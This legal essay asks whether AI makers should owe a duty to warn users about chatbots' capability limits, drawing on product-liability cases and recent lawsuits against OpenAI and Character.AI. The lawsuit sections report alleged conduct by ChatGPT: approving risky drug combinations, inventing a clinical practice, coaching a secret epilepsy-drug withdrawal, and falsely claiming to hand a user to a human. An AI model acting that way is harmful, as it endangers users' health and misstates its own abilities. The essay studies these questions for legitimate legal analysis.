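# Whether the law should require accurate disclosure of what AI systems cannot do

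## What such a duty would cover and who would owe it

AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents fail at some tasks they appear to handle well, and users often cannot tell which. A capability limit is a kind of task or condition in which a system fails, or fails more often than its user would expect. Companies publish statements about these limits, and the systems also generate them in conversation. Whether the law should require such statements, or require them to be accurate, is a question for product liability, consumer protection and AI regulation. The answer also depends partly on experiments, because people can only disclose limits they know about.

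Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in San Francisco in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed by his lawyers, alleges that ChatGPT told him in the summer of 2025 that he could take two antidepressants, nortriptyline and Lexapro, together. The reply contained little about side effects and did not suggest that he ask a pharmacist. It offered hope of a "first true window" in which the floor would feel steady, and ended by offering a step-by-step plan for starting both drugs. The product's label read: "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." The injury in the case involves other advice. Winters says he stayed in his recliner as ChatGPT advised, and in July 2025 he suffered a pulmonary embolism that his doctors attributed to immobility. No court has tested these allegations.

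Who, then, had told Winters anything about what ChatGPT could not do?

### Developer, deployer and model

The developer is the company that trains and releases a model. It describes the model's limits mainly in the system card, a document that reports the model's tests, abilities and known problems. In its card for GPT-4o, the model that Winters used, OpenAI acknowledged that more research was needed on health and medical applications and on the risk that users would come to rely on the model emotionally. OpenAI also wrote that models of this type "can widen access to health-related information". A reader of both passages would not have learned which medical questions the model tended to get wrong.

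Developers also make statements about their products through usage policies and spokesmen. Tech Justice Law notes that in October 2025 OpenAI changed its policies to forbid people from using ChatGPT for personalised medical advice without a licensed professional. After Winters sued, a spokesman told reporters that the company does not intend the chatbot for diagnosis or treatment, according to Entrepreneur's *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI*. These statements concern permission and purpose, and neither describes a capability limit, because a product can do well at tasks its maker never intended and still fail at those its maker advertises.

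The deployer is the business or professional that puts a model to use with customers, patients, clients or staff. OpenAI both trained GPT-4o and ran the app Winters used, but the developer and deployer are often separate. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, compare companies' descriptions of their products with their disclaimers. Microsoft, which had built OpenAI's GPT-4 into its search engine Bing, invited people to "Get an actual answer" but conceded in its disclaimer that Bing "will sometimes misrepresent the information it finds". Llama 2, a model that Meta released for other firms to build on, had no consumer disclaimer. Meta pointed those firms to a guide and an acceptable use policy, so a person chatting with a product built on Llama 2 would see whatever warning the deployer chose to write, if any.

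The duty could also cover what a model says about itself in conversation. In October 2024, when Winters asked about numbness in his thigh, ChatGPT's answer mentioned the importance of consulting a healthcare provider. His lawyers allege that such reminders grew rarer as he used the product more, and they have charted the decline. They also allege that he repeatedly asked whether ChatGPT was certain that he did not need professional care. Such a question is a request for a self-report, a model's own statement about its abilities, confidence or the work it has done. A self-report may be the only statement about limits that many users ever seek.

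A model can also mislead people about its limits without mentioning them, by inventing support for an answer. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, asked ChatGPT whether she could cut her pills without telling her doctor. It approved, and called this a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tolerate. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that several medical professionals had never heard the term. Researchers call such output a hallucination, which *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) defines as plausible output that is unfaithful to the relevant source, policy, evidence or decision context.

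Wan died in February 2026, and her parents are suing OpenAI. Their case shows how hard it can be to identify the limit that should have been disclosed. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan to take her from 400 milligrams a day of the epilepsy drug lamotrigine to nothing in about 25 days, and advised her to keep this from her doctor. The drug's official US label warns that stopping abruptly may increase seizures, and calls for a staged reduction over at least two weeks. The length of the plan therefore did not contradict the label. If the allegations are right, ChatGPT's failure was to encourage a patient with epilepsy to come off the drug by herself and in secret. A warning that ChatGPT makes errors about doses would not have covered this. OpenAI replied that Wan had used an older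 version, since withdrawn. This raises a further difficulty, because a statement of limits is accurate only for a particular version of a model.

### Warning, not misleading, and telling the truth

People who call for accurate disclosure may have quite different legal duties in mind.

A duty to warn obliges a seller to tell users of foreseeable risks that they would not otherwise know about. The seller breaches it by giving no warning or an inadequate one, meaning one too vague, too faint or too well hidden for the risk. The ChatGPT footer is a generic warning that errors are possible. A targeted warning names the tasks or conditions in which the system tends to fail. Winters's lawyers argue that OpenAI owed its users warnings about incorrect medical advice, the limits of its safety features, psychological dependency, harmful content and special dangers to vulnerable people. Only the first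 two concern capability limits. Dependency is a serious harm, but a chatbot could cause it while answering every question correctly.

A duty not to mislead applies to the overall impression a company creates, so it forbids both false claims and true statements that leave a false impression. A company would breach this duty if it advertised its chatbot's high marks on a medical licensing exam but omitted that the chatbot does much worse with real patients who describe their symptoms badly. If the company had never mentioned medicine, this duty would not have required it to disclose that weakness.

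A duty to say only what is true applies to each statement by itself, whatever impression it leaves. Wachter and colleagues propose a version of it for companies that provide large language models, the type of system behind chatbots. They found that existing EU law contains only limited, sector-specific truth duties. ChatGPT's remark to Wan about a common clinical practice would breach this duty. So would a trivial false claim that no customer noticed or acted on, which would not normally breach a duty not to mislead.

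The footer is accurate, because ChatGPT can make mistakes. A law that required only accuracy would therefore not have changed the label on Winters's screen. Anyone who thinks the label is insufficient would need to argue for a duty to warn, or argue that a mild footer under a confidently worded medical answer is misleading.

### Companies answer for the model

None of these duties binds ChatGPT itself, because neither American nor European law currently gives AI systems duties of their own. Nobody can sue a model, and a model has no money to pay damages. Some writers propose that AI systems should one day owe duties directly. For now, the practical question is what companies owe, including how far a company is responsible for its model's statements about itself.

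Companies have tried to avoid liability for what their chatbots say, so far with little success. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, the airline argued that the chatbot on its website was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same site. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that in a family's suit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the defence that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. California law reportedly also bars AI companies from arguing in their defence that a chatbot acted autonomously, though the source for this is only a short summary by the medical site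 Omnicuris.

How a model presents its role can matter as much as how it presents its knowledge. Winters argues that ChatGPT went beyond giving information and practised medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. His lawyers add that OpenAI's design made ChatGPT look like a professional who could offer safe medical advice. This objection is to the role ChatGPT took on, and it applies whether or not a particular piece of advice was sound.

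American lawyers usually sue companies under two standards of liability at once. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from another suit over ChatGPT, alleges failure to warn under both negligence and strict liability. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so the court considers what the company tested, what it learned and what a careful company would have done about it. Under strict liability, the seller is liable however careful it was, as long as the product was defective and the defect caused the injury. A missing or inadequate warning can count as a defect.

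In California, according to Winters's lawyers, strict liability for failure to warn covers only dangers that were "known or knowable" given the scientific and technical knowledge available when the maker distributed the product. A small developer might test its chatbot as thoroughly as any careful firm of its size would and still miss a weakness on drug interactions that specialists had already documented. It would have a decent defence to a negligence claim but a poor one to a strict liability claim, because the weakness was knowable. The plaintiff would still have to prove the other elements covered in the next section. Whether strict liability applies at all is also disputed, because it generally covers products and not services, which is why these complaints describe ChatGPT as a product.

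### Two ways for a statement of confidence to be good

When a company or a model gives a figure for its reliability, researchers judge such figures by two easily confused properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual success, so 70 per cent of claims made with 70 per cent confidence should prove true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail (the term does not refer to unequal treatment here).

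Three hypothetical systems each attempt ten tasks, stating a confidence before each one, and get seven right and three wrong. Pairing every success with every failure gives 7 × 3 = 21 pairs for each system. The discrimination score is the share of those pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means every success had a higher confidence than every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

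| System | Stated confidence and results | Calibrated? | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all ten tasks; seven right | Yes | 0.5 |
| B | 90% on seven tasks, all right; 80% on three, all wrong | No | 1.0 |
| C | 100% on five tasks, all right; 40% on five, two right | Yes | 0.86 |

System C's score comes from 15 pairs in the right order and 6 ties, so (15 + 3) / 21 = 0.86.

System A reports its success rate accurately but doesn't help a user work out which three answers to check. System B overstates its reliability, with an average confidence of 87 per cent and a success rate of 70 per cent, yet a user who learned to check every answer marked 80 per cent would catch every error. If the law required only accurate confidence figures, System A would comply and System B would not.

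The footer on ChatGPT is similar to System A, but cruder. It applies equally to every answer, so it cannot help anyone tell good answers from bad ones. A targeted warning is meant to give users some outside help with this by identifying the kinds of task that deserve suspicion.

### The positions in dispute

Some people think AI makers should warn users directly about what their systems cannot do, as sellers of other dangerous products must. Others would have makers warn the professionals and businesses in between, as the learned-intermediary rule lets a drug company warn the prescribing doctor instead of the patient. A third group prefers public rules on disclosure and deception to lawsuits after the fact, and a fourth would hold a model's own statements to a standard of truth. Sceptics reply that disclosure changes little, whoever provides it. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether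 models can report their own limits, whether makers can know and state those limits in advance, and whether people act on warnings.

The law discussed here is mainly American and European. OpenAI is based in California, so people injured elsewhere tend to sue there, as Winters did from Florida, and American courts largely created the learned-intermediary rule. The European Union has gone further by statute. Its AI Act contains general transparency duties, including a duty to inform users, that apply whether or not anyone has been hurt.

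## The case for a maker's duty to warn users

A company tests its chatbot on thousands of questions before release and sees users' complaints afterwards. Someone who asks the chatbot about her medication sees only one answer, and she can't tell from how smoothly it reads whether it is right. American product law has long dealt with such gaps between what makers and users know, in suits over boats, vaccines and power saws. People who want AI makers to warn users directly mostly want courts to apply that law to chatbots.

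### Why the duty falls on the maker

In *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* (1999), a case about a farm cultivator, the Supreme Court of Iowa based the duty to warn on superior knowledge, meaning that someone who can foresee a danger owes a warning to people who know less about it. In *Pavlides v. Galveston Yacht Basin, Inc.* (1984), a suit over a fishing boat, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit gave two other reasons. A warning that costs the maker little can prevent severe losses, and users have a right to decide for themselves whether to run a risk. The second reason would hold even if warnings saved few people. A man who would have asked a chatbot about his prescription despite a warning has still been denied an informed choice if nobody told him how often it gets prescriptions wrong.

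Makers have a motive not to volunteer warnings. Geistfeld (1997), in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, gives the example of an outdoor gas grill. Some people who live in flats would like to barbecue indoors and would put up with the smoke, but fewer of them realise that a leaking grill can explode in a closed room. If the seller tells them, it loses the sale. Competition between sellers doesn't remove this motive. In Geistfeld's example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $1,000 injury costs the buyer $10 on average, yet a buyer who has never heard of the risk won't pay $5 for the part that removes it. An AI developer faces much the same incentive as the grill seller. A notice that its chatbot is poor at drug interactions would drive away some users, the ones who most need to read it.

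Courts have usually treated the cost of a warning as close to zero. *Risk-Utility Analysis in the Failure to Warn Context* (Rheingold and Feinglass, 1997) collects the decisions. In one, about an infant injured by undiluted liquid glucose, an Alaska court thought the cost so small that the balance "must always be struck in favor of the obligation to warn". In another, a court required the maker of a polio vaccine to warn of a one-in-a-million chance of catching polio from it. A line on a screen costs less than a printed label, and a chatbot could show a notice about medicines only to people who ask about medicines. Finding out what the notice should say costs more than displaying it.

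### What a plaintiff has to prove

Suppose a developer's own tests show that its chatbot misses one in five dangerous drug combinations. The developer publishes only a general notice about mistakes, and a user who trusts the chatbot takes two drugs together and falls ill. Her failure-to-warn claim will fail if the danger was obvious, and to win she must show that the developer knew or should have known of the risk, that it did not warn adequately, and that this failure caused her injury.

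The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, set out the rule in section 2(c) of its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which has no force in a state until the state's courts adopt it. Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting them makes the product "not reasonably safe". Rheingold and Feinglass, commenting on a draft of the section, point out that "foreseeable", "reasonable" and "reasonably" all bring in the standard of negligence. The Supreme Court of Iowa likewise treated negligence and strict liability as merged in warning cases. So the difference between the two standards is slight in some states, though it can matter in California.

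In the hypothetical case, the developer's knowledge is easy to prove because it ran the tests. A developer that never tested would not be much safer. Under Massachusetts's model jury instructions, *Products Liability Claims* (2025), a seller must warn of risks it could have foreseen at the time of sale or discovered by reasonable testing before putting the product on the market. New Mexico's instruction, in NMOneSource's *Duty of the supplier; warning*, excuses a supplier that did not know of a risk only if ordinary care would not have revealed it. The Fifth Circuit holds manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. These rules encourage testing, since a company can't avoid liability by staying ignorant of what a competent tester would have found.

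The claim also requires an injury. Warning law developed around harm to people and property, so it fits a drug error much better than a coding agent that skips half its work without reporting it and delays a client by a month. Requiring companies to disclose limits like the coding agent's will take another source of law.

### What makes a warning adequate

In the boat case, the court had to decide how much a maker must say. In February 1976, Sam Pavlides and four friends went fishing in the Gulf of Mexico in his Robalo 236, and only one of them came back. Earlier Robalos were full of foam and almost unsinkable. The 236 had a large hollow space under the deck, the bilge, with a drain plug below the waterline. In later tests on the boat, water ran into the bilge for about 11 minutes before any showed on deck. Less than four minutes after that, the boat had filled and was leaning to one side.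 By the time anyone could see the water, it had probably reached the batteries and knocked out the pump.

The sales pamphlet advertised "85 percent closed-cell foam" for a boat that was about 25 percent foamed, and the dealer told Pavlides it was unsinkable. The owner's manual mentioned neither the hollow bilge nor the danger of flooding. Its instructions and drawings described the older, foam-filled boats, and a reader could easily have taken them to cover the 236. AI developers run a similar risk whenever they replace a model but keep the old model's description of limits.

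The trial judge found the instructions sufficient because a manufacturer may assume its customers know how to use the product. The Fifth Circuit rejected that assumption for complex products sold to the general public. It applied a test from an earlier Texas case, under which a warning must be designed so that it can reasonably be expected to "catch the attention of the consumer". The warning must also "be comprehensible and give a fair indication of the specific risks" and "be of an intensity justified by the magnitude of the risk". The court ruled that AMF's manual and pamphlet were inadequate for the average buyer as a matter of law. It did not hold AMF liable, but sent the case back so that AMF could try to prove that Pavlides already knew of the danger.

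The ChatGPT footer is easy to understand. A jury would have to decide whether it catches users' attention, though people can easily stop noticing a line that never changes. The footer doesn't describe specific risks. Its wording is also equally mild for every question, so a user who asks about stopping an epilepsy drug sees the same warning as one who asks for a limerick. Massachusetts jurors may consider a warning's tone and whether it conveyed enough urgency.

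Courts do not require warnings to cover every detail. In *Hood v. Ryobi* (1999), which Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reprints, a man took the guards off his new mitre saw to cut a thick piece of wood and kept working without them. About twenty minutes later, the blade flew off and took part of his thumb. At least seven warnings, on the saw and in the manual, had told him to keep the guards on. He had read most of them, but he thought the guards were only there to keep fingers and clothing away from the blade, and he argued that Ryobi should have explained that the blade could come loose. The judges disagreed, holding that Maryland law does not require "an encyclopedic warning" and that labels that try to cover every accident become too long to read.

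OpenAI could rely on this decision, because the footer's "Check important info" is also an instruction, and a user who followed it would avoid most injuries from bad advice. But Hood could see whether his saw's guards were on, and someone reading a chatbot's answer has no comparable sign of danger. If she must take every important answer to a pharmacist, the chatbot saves her very little, so she needs to know which ones to check. Ryobi gave saw users that kind of specific guidance, because its labels identified the one thing never to do.

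Even a good warning would not settle a developer's liability. Under the Massachusetts instructions, a maker that could prevent serious harm with a slight design change can't avoid liability merely by warning of the harm. If a developer could easily make its chatbot refuse to plan a patient's withdrawal from an epilepsy drug, a notice about the danger would be a poor substitute.

### "Everyone knows chatbots make mistakes"

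Developers can reply that the notice is on the screen, newspapers report chatbot errors, and regular users have caught a few themselves. Under the Massachusetts instructions, a seller need not warn of risks that are obvious or that the plaintiff already knew about, because another warning would probably have changed nothing. New Mexico has a similar exception for risks that a supplier can expect users to know. If chatbot error is such a risk, the claim fails however poor the label was.

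The trial judge in the boat case reasoned in much the same way. He found that any prudent boater must have known it was unsafe to leave a bilge open to the sea. The Fifth Circuit replied that the danger that mattered was a plug slipping out by accident and starting a chain of failures that would sink the boat unless someone stopped it at once. An ordinary buyer could know that the plug belonged in its hole without suspecting any of this. The court relied on its earlier ruling that telling insulation workers that asbestos dust "may be harmful" did not warn them of asbestosis or cancer. In a later case about warning cones in a Texas supermarket, the Fifth Circuit (2021) applied a comparable rule from the law of dangerous premises, under which a warning must identify the particular condition and "be careful" is not enough.

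The same reasoning works well for chatbots. Bowen Wan, the software engineer with epilepsy, very likely knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, but she may not have known that it might endorse a patient's own plan to stop taking an epilepsy drug without telling her doctor. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, OpenAI would have to prove that she knew of the specific hazard and how severe the harm could be. Her parents would first have to prove that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that the model tended to endorse such plans, and one conversation doesn't establish a tendency.

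No warning could list every way a chatbot goes wrong, but the asbestos ruling suggests a sensible level of detail. The court expected the maker to tell workers about the diseases, not to predict who would get which one. A warning that a chatbot tends to approve risky medication changes when the user proposes them would be about as specific, if tests confirmed the tendency. The duty may also lapse once a failure is notorious enough. After years of news stories about lawyers citing invented cases in court filings, a developer could plausibly argue that every lawyer knows chatbots make up cases.

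### Whether the warning would have changed anything

A plaintiff who proves that a warning was inadequate must also show that an adequate one would have prevented her injury. This is hard to prove about a warning that never existed. Many American courts therefore apply a heeding presumption, which assumes that the user would have read and followed an adequate warning unless the maker shows otherwise. The Fifth Circuit applied it in the boat case, where the buyer, Pavlides, had died and could not testify. The judges suggested that he might have bought another boat or fitted an automatic pump if AMF had warned him properly.

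Geistfeld reports that a great many jurisdictions had adopted the presumption by the 1990s, and that elsewhere a plaintiff's own testimony often had the same effect. Two law professors, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, wanted to replace the presumption with a close inquiry into what each plaintiff would have done. They thought courts were too quick to find warnings inadequate, which pushed sellers to warn about everything. They were also the reporters, or lead drafters, of the Third Restatement. Jacobson (2022) notes that its final version dropped the earlier Restatement's language about presumptions and shifted burdens of proof, although some states still apply the presumption.

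Geistfeld defends the presumption that a plaintiff would have heeded a warning most firmly for risks that remain even when a product is properly designed and properly used. A customer can avoid such a risk only by declining the product, and a plaintiff can seldom offer more than her own word that she would have done so. Without the presumption, sellers would rarely pay damages for hiding these risks and would have little reason to disclose them. A chatbot's residual errors look like a risk of this kind, at least until developers learn to remove them. In Geistfeld's view, the presumption matters less for instructions about safe use, such as a notice telling patients not to change a dose on the chatbot's advice.

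The medical suits show how far the presumption can help a plaintiff. Scott Winters had the footer on his screen and carried on, so OpenAI could argue that he would have ignored a stronger notice too. His lawyers could answer that he kept asking ChatGPT whether it was certain, which suggests he cared about its limits. His harder problem is linking the warning to the injury. A notice about drug combinations would not have prevented his embolism, even if he had heeded it. He needs to show that OpenAI should have warned users about the kind of advice that kept him in his chair.

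Some states are less generous to plaintiffs than the Fifth Circuit was. In Florida, a plaintiff who did not read the label generally cannot show that a bad label caused the harm. That rule is hard to reconcile with a complaint that the label was too easy to miss, since a plaintiff who missed the label did not read it. Like the presumption, the rule rests on a guess about how people behave around warnings, which experiments can test.

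### Limits that come to light after release

Developers learn a great deal about a model only once millions of people are using it. Section 10 of the Restatement covers what a seller learns after the sale. A reasonable seller would give a late warning when four conditions hold:

- it knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- it can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk;
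- it can communicate the warning effectively, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The Supreme Court of Iowa adopted these conditions in the cultivator case. In 1993 a farmer, Leo Lovick, pulled out the pin that secured one of the machine's folding wings, and the wing fell on him. The maker, Wil-Rich, had first heard of such an accident in 1983, and nine came to light in all. A competitor, Deere, began tracing the owners of its similar machine in 1983. Wil-Rich learned of Deere's programme in 1987 but did not start its own until 1994, mainly because it was hard to find people who had bought cultivators years before. A jury awarded the Lovicks about $2 million. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury to consider such difficulties.

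Those difficulties mostly disappear when the developer runs the chatbot itself. OpenAI has its customers' accounts and could show every ChatGPT user a new notice within a day. The second and third conditions would be easy to meet, and any dispute would be about how serious the risk was and when the company learned of it. Companies that release a model for others to download are closer to Wil-Rich's position. Meta cannot know who is chatting with a product that another firm built on Llama 2, although it can warn the firms it knows about.

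The court also let the jury hear what Deere, a competitor, had learned and done about a similar machine. This suggests that if one AI developer publishes a weakness that its rivals' models probably share, a plaintiff could use the publication to argue that the rivals should have checked. Under the Massachusetts instructions, after the sale a seller need not warn of infrequent accidents that are unlikely to cause significant harm, but it may have to warn of a rare one that is likely to. Under that limit, developers would not have to announce every small error that users report.

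### The claims against chatbot makers

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the Middle District of Florida, was an early test of these rules. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 at age 14, after months of conversations with chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

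Conway let the failure-to-warn claim proceed. The defendants had objected that Garcia never claimed she usually read software warnings, but Conway knew of no authority requiring Garcia to claim this. It was enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known of its dangers. Conway also found that the defendants could owe a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. According to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026), she also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker because it had allegedly contributed technology to the chatbot, which matters for developers whose models are used in other firms' products.

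The ruling decided less than some news coverage suggested. On the First Amendment, Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She later refused to let the defendants appeal the question early. In January 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms, so no jury weighed the evidence. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such intermediate victories might give plaintiffs false hope.

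Most court claims about AI makers' warnings are still allegations. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco in August 2025, after his suicide, alleging failure to warn under both negligence and strict liability. That same month, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This is a capability limit that a parent might well have wanted to know about sooner. Rinkerman counts seven suits filed in California's state courts in 2025 that blame OpenAI for users' suicides.

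One of the California suits concerns Zane Shamblin, who died at 23. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), his parents allege that ChatGPT's humanlike design concealed its limitations. They also allege that it displayed a message about handing him over to a human, which it could not do, and then continued the conversation. If that is right, the product misstated its abilities at a critical moment. However, their failure-to-warn claim is mainly about psychological dependency, so a court could uphold it without ruling on any duty to disclose what a model does badly.

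*Joshi v. OpenAI*, filed in a federal court in Florida in May 2026, is more explicit about errors. The plaintiff represents the estate of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Rinkerman's summary, the complaint lists among ChatGPT's hazards false output that looks authoritative, invented citations and other "unpredictable failure modes". It also calls the hazards "obvious", which does not help a failure-to-warn claim. The shooting is a poor test of a duty to disclose errors, because the core allegation is that ChatGPT gave the gunman useful information and encouragement. The medical suits brought by Winters and by Wan's parents are much better tests, because both mainly allege bad advice.

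### Products, services and Section 230

Courts disagree on whether software is a product, a question that matters most for strict liability. Judge Conway of the Middle District of Florida reviewed the split. One California judge had thought Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state had let product claims over features of social media platforms go forward. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and information as products. But a Florida judge had found the ride-hailing app Lyft to be a product where the plaintiff claimed that a defect in the app had distracted a driver. Conway likewise treated Character.AI's app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, and not from the ideas or expressions in it.

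That line is hard to apply to a claim about capability limits. If ChatGPT gives a patient bad advice about a drug, the defendant will argue that her claim is about ideas, because the advice consists of words. Her best answer is that she is suing over something missing from the product, a notice that the maker could have written before she typed a question. Conway did not need to decide between these arguments. A plaintiff can partly protect herself by also claiming negligence, which doesn't depend in the same way on calling the chatbot a product.

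Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is the other large uncertainty. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it has long protected websites from suits over what their users post. The *Joshi* complaint argues in advance that this protection does not extend to a company responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, and that ChatGPT composes its own answers, while a website merely hosts what other people write. This seems the better reading for text that no user wrote, though a defendant could point out that the user's prompt and other people's writing shaped it. Garcia's case gives little guidance because the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the argument that the app was a service. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*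 (January 2026) still described the roles of Section 230 and the First Amendment as unsettled.

Congress could itself settle whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify them as products and make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care over instructions and warnings. A claimant would still have to prove that the failure was a proximate cause of the harm.

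## The case for warning professionals and deployers instead

The maker of a prescription drug must warn of its dangers, but under the learned-intermediary rule, American courts generally let it warn the doctor instead of the patient. A similar rule for AI would let a developer meet its duty by telling a hospital, law firm or other deployer where a model fails. A radiologist who learns that a tool misses small fractures in children can check children's X-rays more closely, while a parent can do little with the same information.

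### Why the warning goes to the doctor

The Supreme Court of California explained the rule in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, a case about electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through a patient's head to set off a seizure. Justice Groban (2024) wrote for a unanimous court that doctors are trained to weigh a treatment's risks and also know the patient's needs. Patients usually can't evaluate technical information from a manufacturer, and some might refuse a treatment that would save their lives. So the manufacturer warns the doctor, who adds his own knowledge and advises the patient.

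The maker must disclose every risk except those that are speculative, those so remote and insignificant as to be negligible, and those the medical profession already knows. Under this rule, an AI developer could probably skip the generic warning that chatbots make mistakes, since doctors know that by now. It would still have to disclose a pattern of errors that doctors had not heard of, so the rule would mostly require targeted warnings.

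The doctor must then explain the treatment's risks, its chance of success and the risks of going without it, and the patient decides. If the maker warned the doctor properly and he didn't pass the warning on, the patient can sue him but not the maker. She can sue the maker if it never warned the doctor, even though it had no duty to warn her directly.

### What Michelle Himes had to prove

Himes had severe depression. Her doctors tried at least nine drugs, but she got worse and went into hospital several times. Dr Raymond Fidaleo then gave her electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) 26 times, using a machine made by Somatics. She alleges that it left her with permanent brain damage and severe amnesia, and that she had heard only about short-term memory loss. Somatics replied that a better warning would have made no difference, because Fidaleo had testified that he would have recommended ECT anyway.

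The federal trial judge accepted this and dismissed the claim. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit asked California's highest court whether the doctor's testimony defeated the claim, and the court said it did not. A plaintiff can prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed a stronger warning on to her, and that an objectively prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment even if the doctor still advised it.

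Himes might be able to prove the first part, that Fidaleo would have learned of a stronger warning and told her, because the Ninth Circuit thought the evidence left this open to dispute. Somatics's lawyer argued that Fidaleo had never read any of the material the company sent him, so no warning could have reached her, however it was worded. The California judges declined to say whether that would defeat the claim.

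The second part looks much harder. The jury would have to imagine a prudent woman with Himes's history who hears that ECT might permanently damage her brain but that her doctor still recommends it. Jurors could consider how ill she was, what else she had tried, how well established the treatment was and how much good it was likely to do. Nearly all of this favours Somatics, because nine drugs had failed and doctors have used ECT for decades. Groban conceded that a prudent patient would rarely refuse a last resort that her doctor thought necessary to save her life, but he left the decision to the federal courts.

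Jurors should also consider the patient's own circumstances. Groban cited the case of a largely paralysed man who relied on his arms to move about. Physical therapy alone had already improved his shoulder by about 20 per cent. A California court had held that a jury could believe a prudent person in his place would have refused a procedure that might tear the shoulder further. Himes can't win just by testifying that she would have refused her own treatment, because the court distrusted hindsight. That leaves her worse off than a plaintiff with a heeding presumption.

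This test suits treatments better than software. A patient can refuse ECT, but she seldom chooses the program her doctor consults and may not know that he uses one. If a hospital's AI tool fails to flag a dangerous drug combination, a warning would have been meant to make the doctor check combinations himself. The injured patient would do better to prove causation in the older way, which *Himes* still allows, by showing that the doctor would have acted differently if warned.

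### Boats, ski boots and asbestos

Courts apply a looser version of the rule to middlemen who are not doctors. Craig Feasel was a passenger in a fishing boat in Utah that hit something and threw him and the driver, Monty Martinez, into the water. Martinez was not wearing the lanyard that would have stopped the engine. An unmanned boat tends to turn sharply and keep circling, which the industry calls the "circle of death", and the propeller struck Feasel at least three times. The makers of the boat and the engine argued that they had warned the boat's owner and could leave him to warn his passengers.

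In *Feasel v. Tracker Marine* (2021), Chief Justice Durrant held that a maker owes the ultimate user, including passengers, a duty to warn, but can sometimes fulfil it by warning an intermediary. Whether it can depends on what is reasonable in the circumstances, and courts should consider how grave the risk is, how likely the intermediary is to pass the warning on, and how feasible and effective a direct warning would be.

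The intermediary must also be sophisticated, or have knowledge "equal to that of the supplier". An amateur boat owner may not qualify. Martinez swore that he knew the boat could spin in bad weather but did not know it could spin in calm water, as it did that day. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to apply the new test.

A ski rental shop was a better intermediary in an older California case. A company knew that its bindings did not work properly with certain untreated plastic boots. It taught the shop to recognise and treat those boots but did not warn skiers. The judges accepted this because the company had no effective way to reach the skiers and the shop had its own duty to look after them. The shop could also remove the danger by treating the boots, which skiers could not have done even if warned. A deployer is in a similar position if it can test a model on its own customers'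 questions and block the ones the model handles badly.

In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), the Supreme Court of California turned these ideas into a defence for suppliers. The supplier must prove that it either warned the buyer adequately or knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn people further down the supply chain.

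Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to the manufacturer Johns-Manville. William Webb handled Johns-Manville's pipes at work in the 1970s, and in 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. A jury put 18 per cent of the fault on Special Electric. The trial judge overturned that verdict after Special Electric argued that Johns-Manville was too sophisticated to need a warning. Even Webb's expert knew of no American company that understood asbestos better than Johns-Manville did.

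The Supreme Court disagreed with the trial judge. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but there was no evidence that it knew how much worse crocidolite was, and at least one Special Electric salesman had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A former employee testified that Johns-Manville had failed to warn even its own workers before the mid-1970s.

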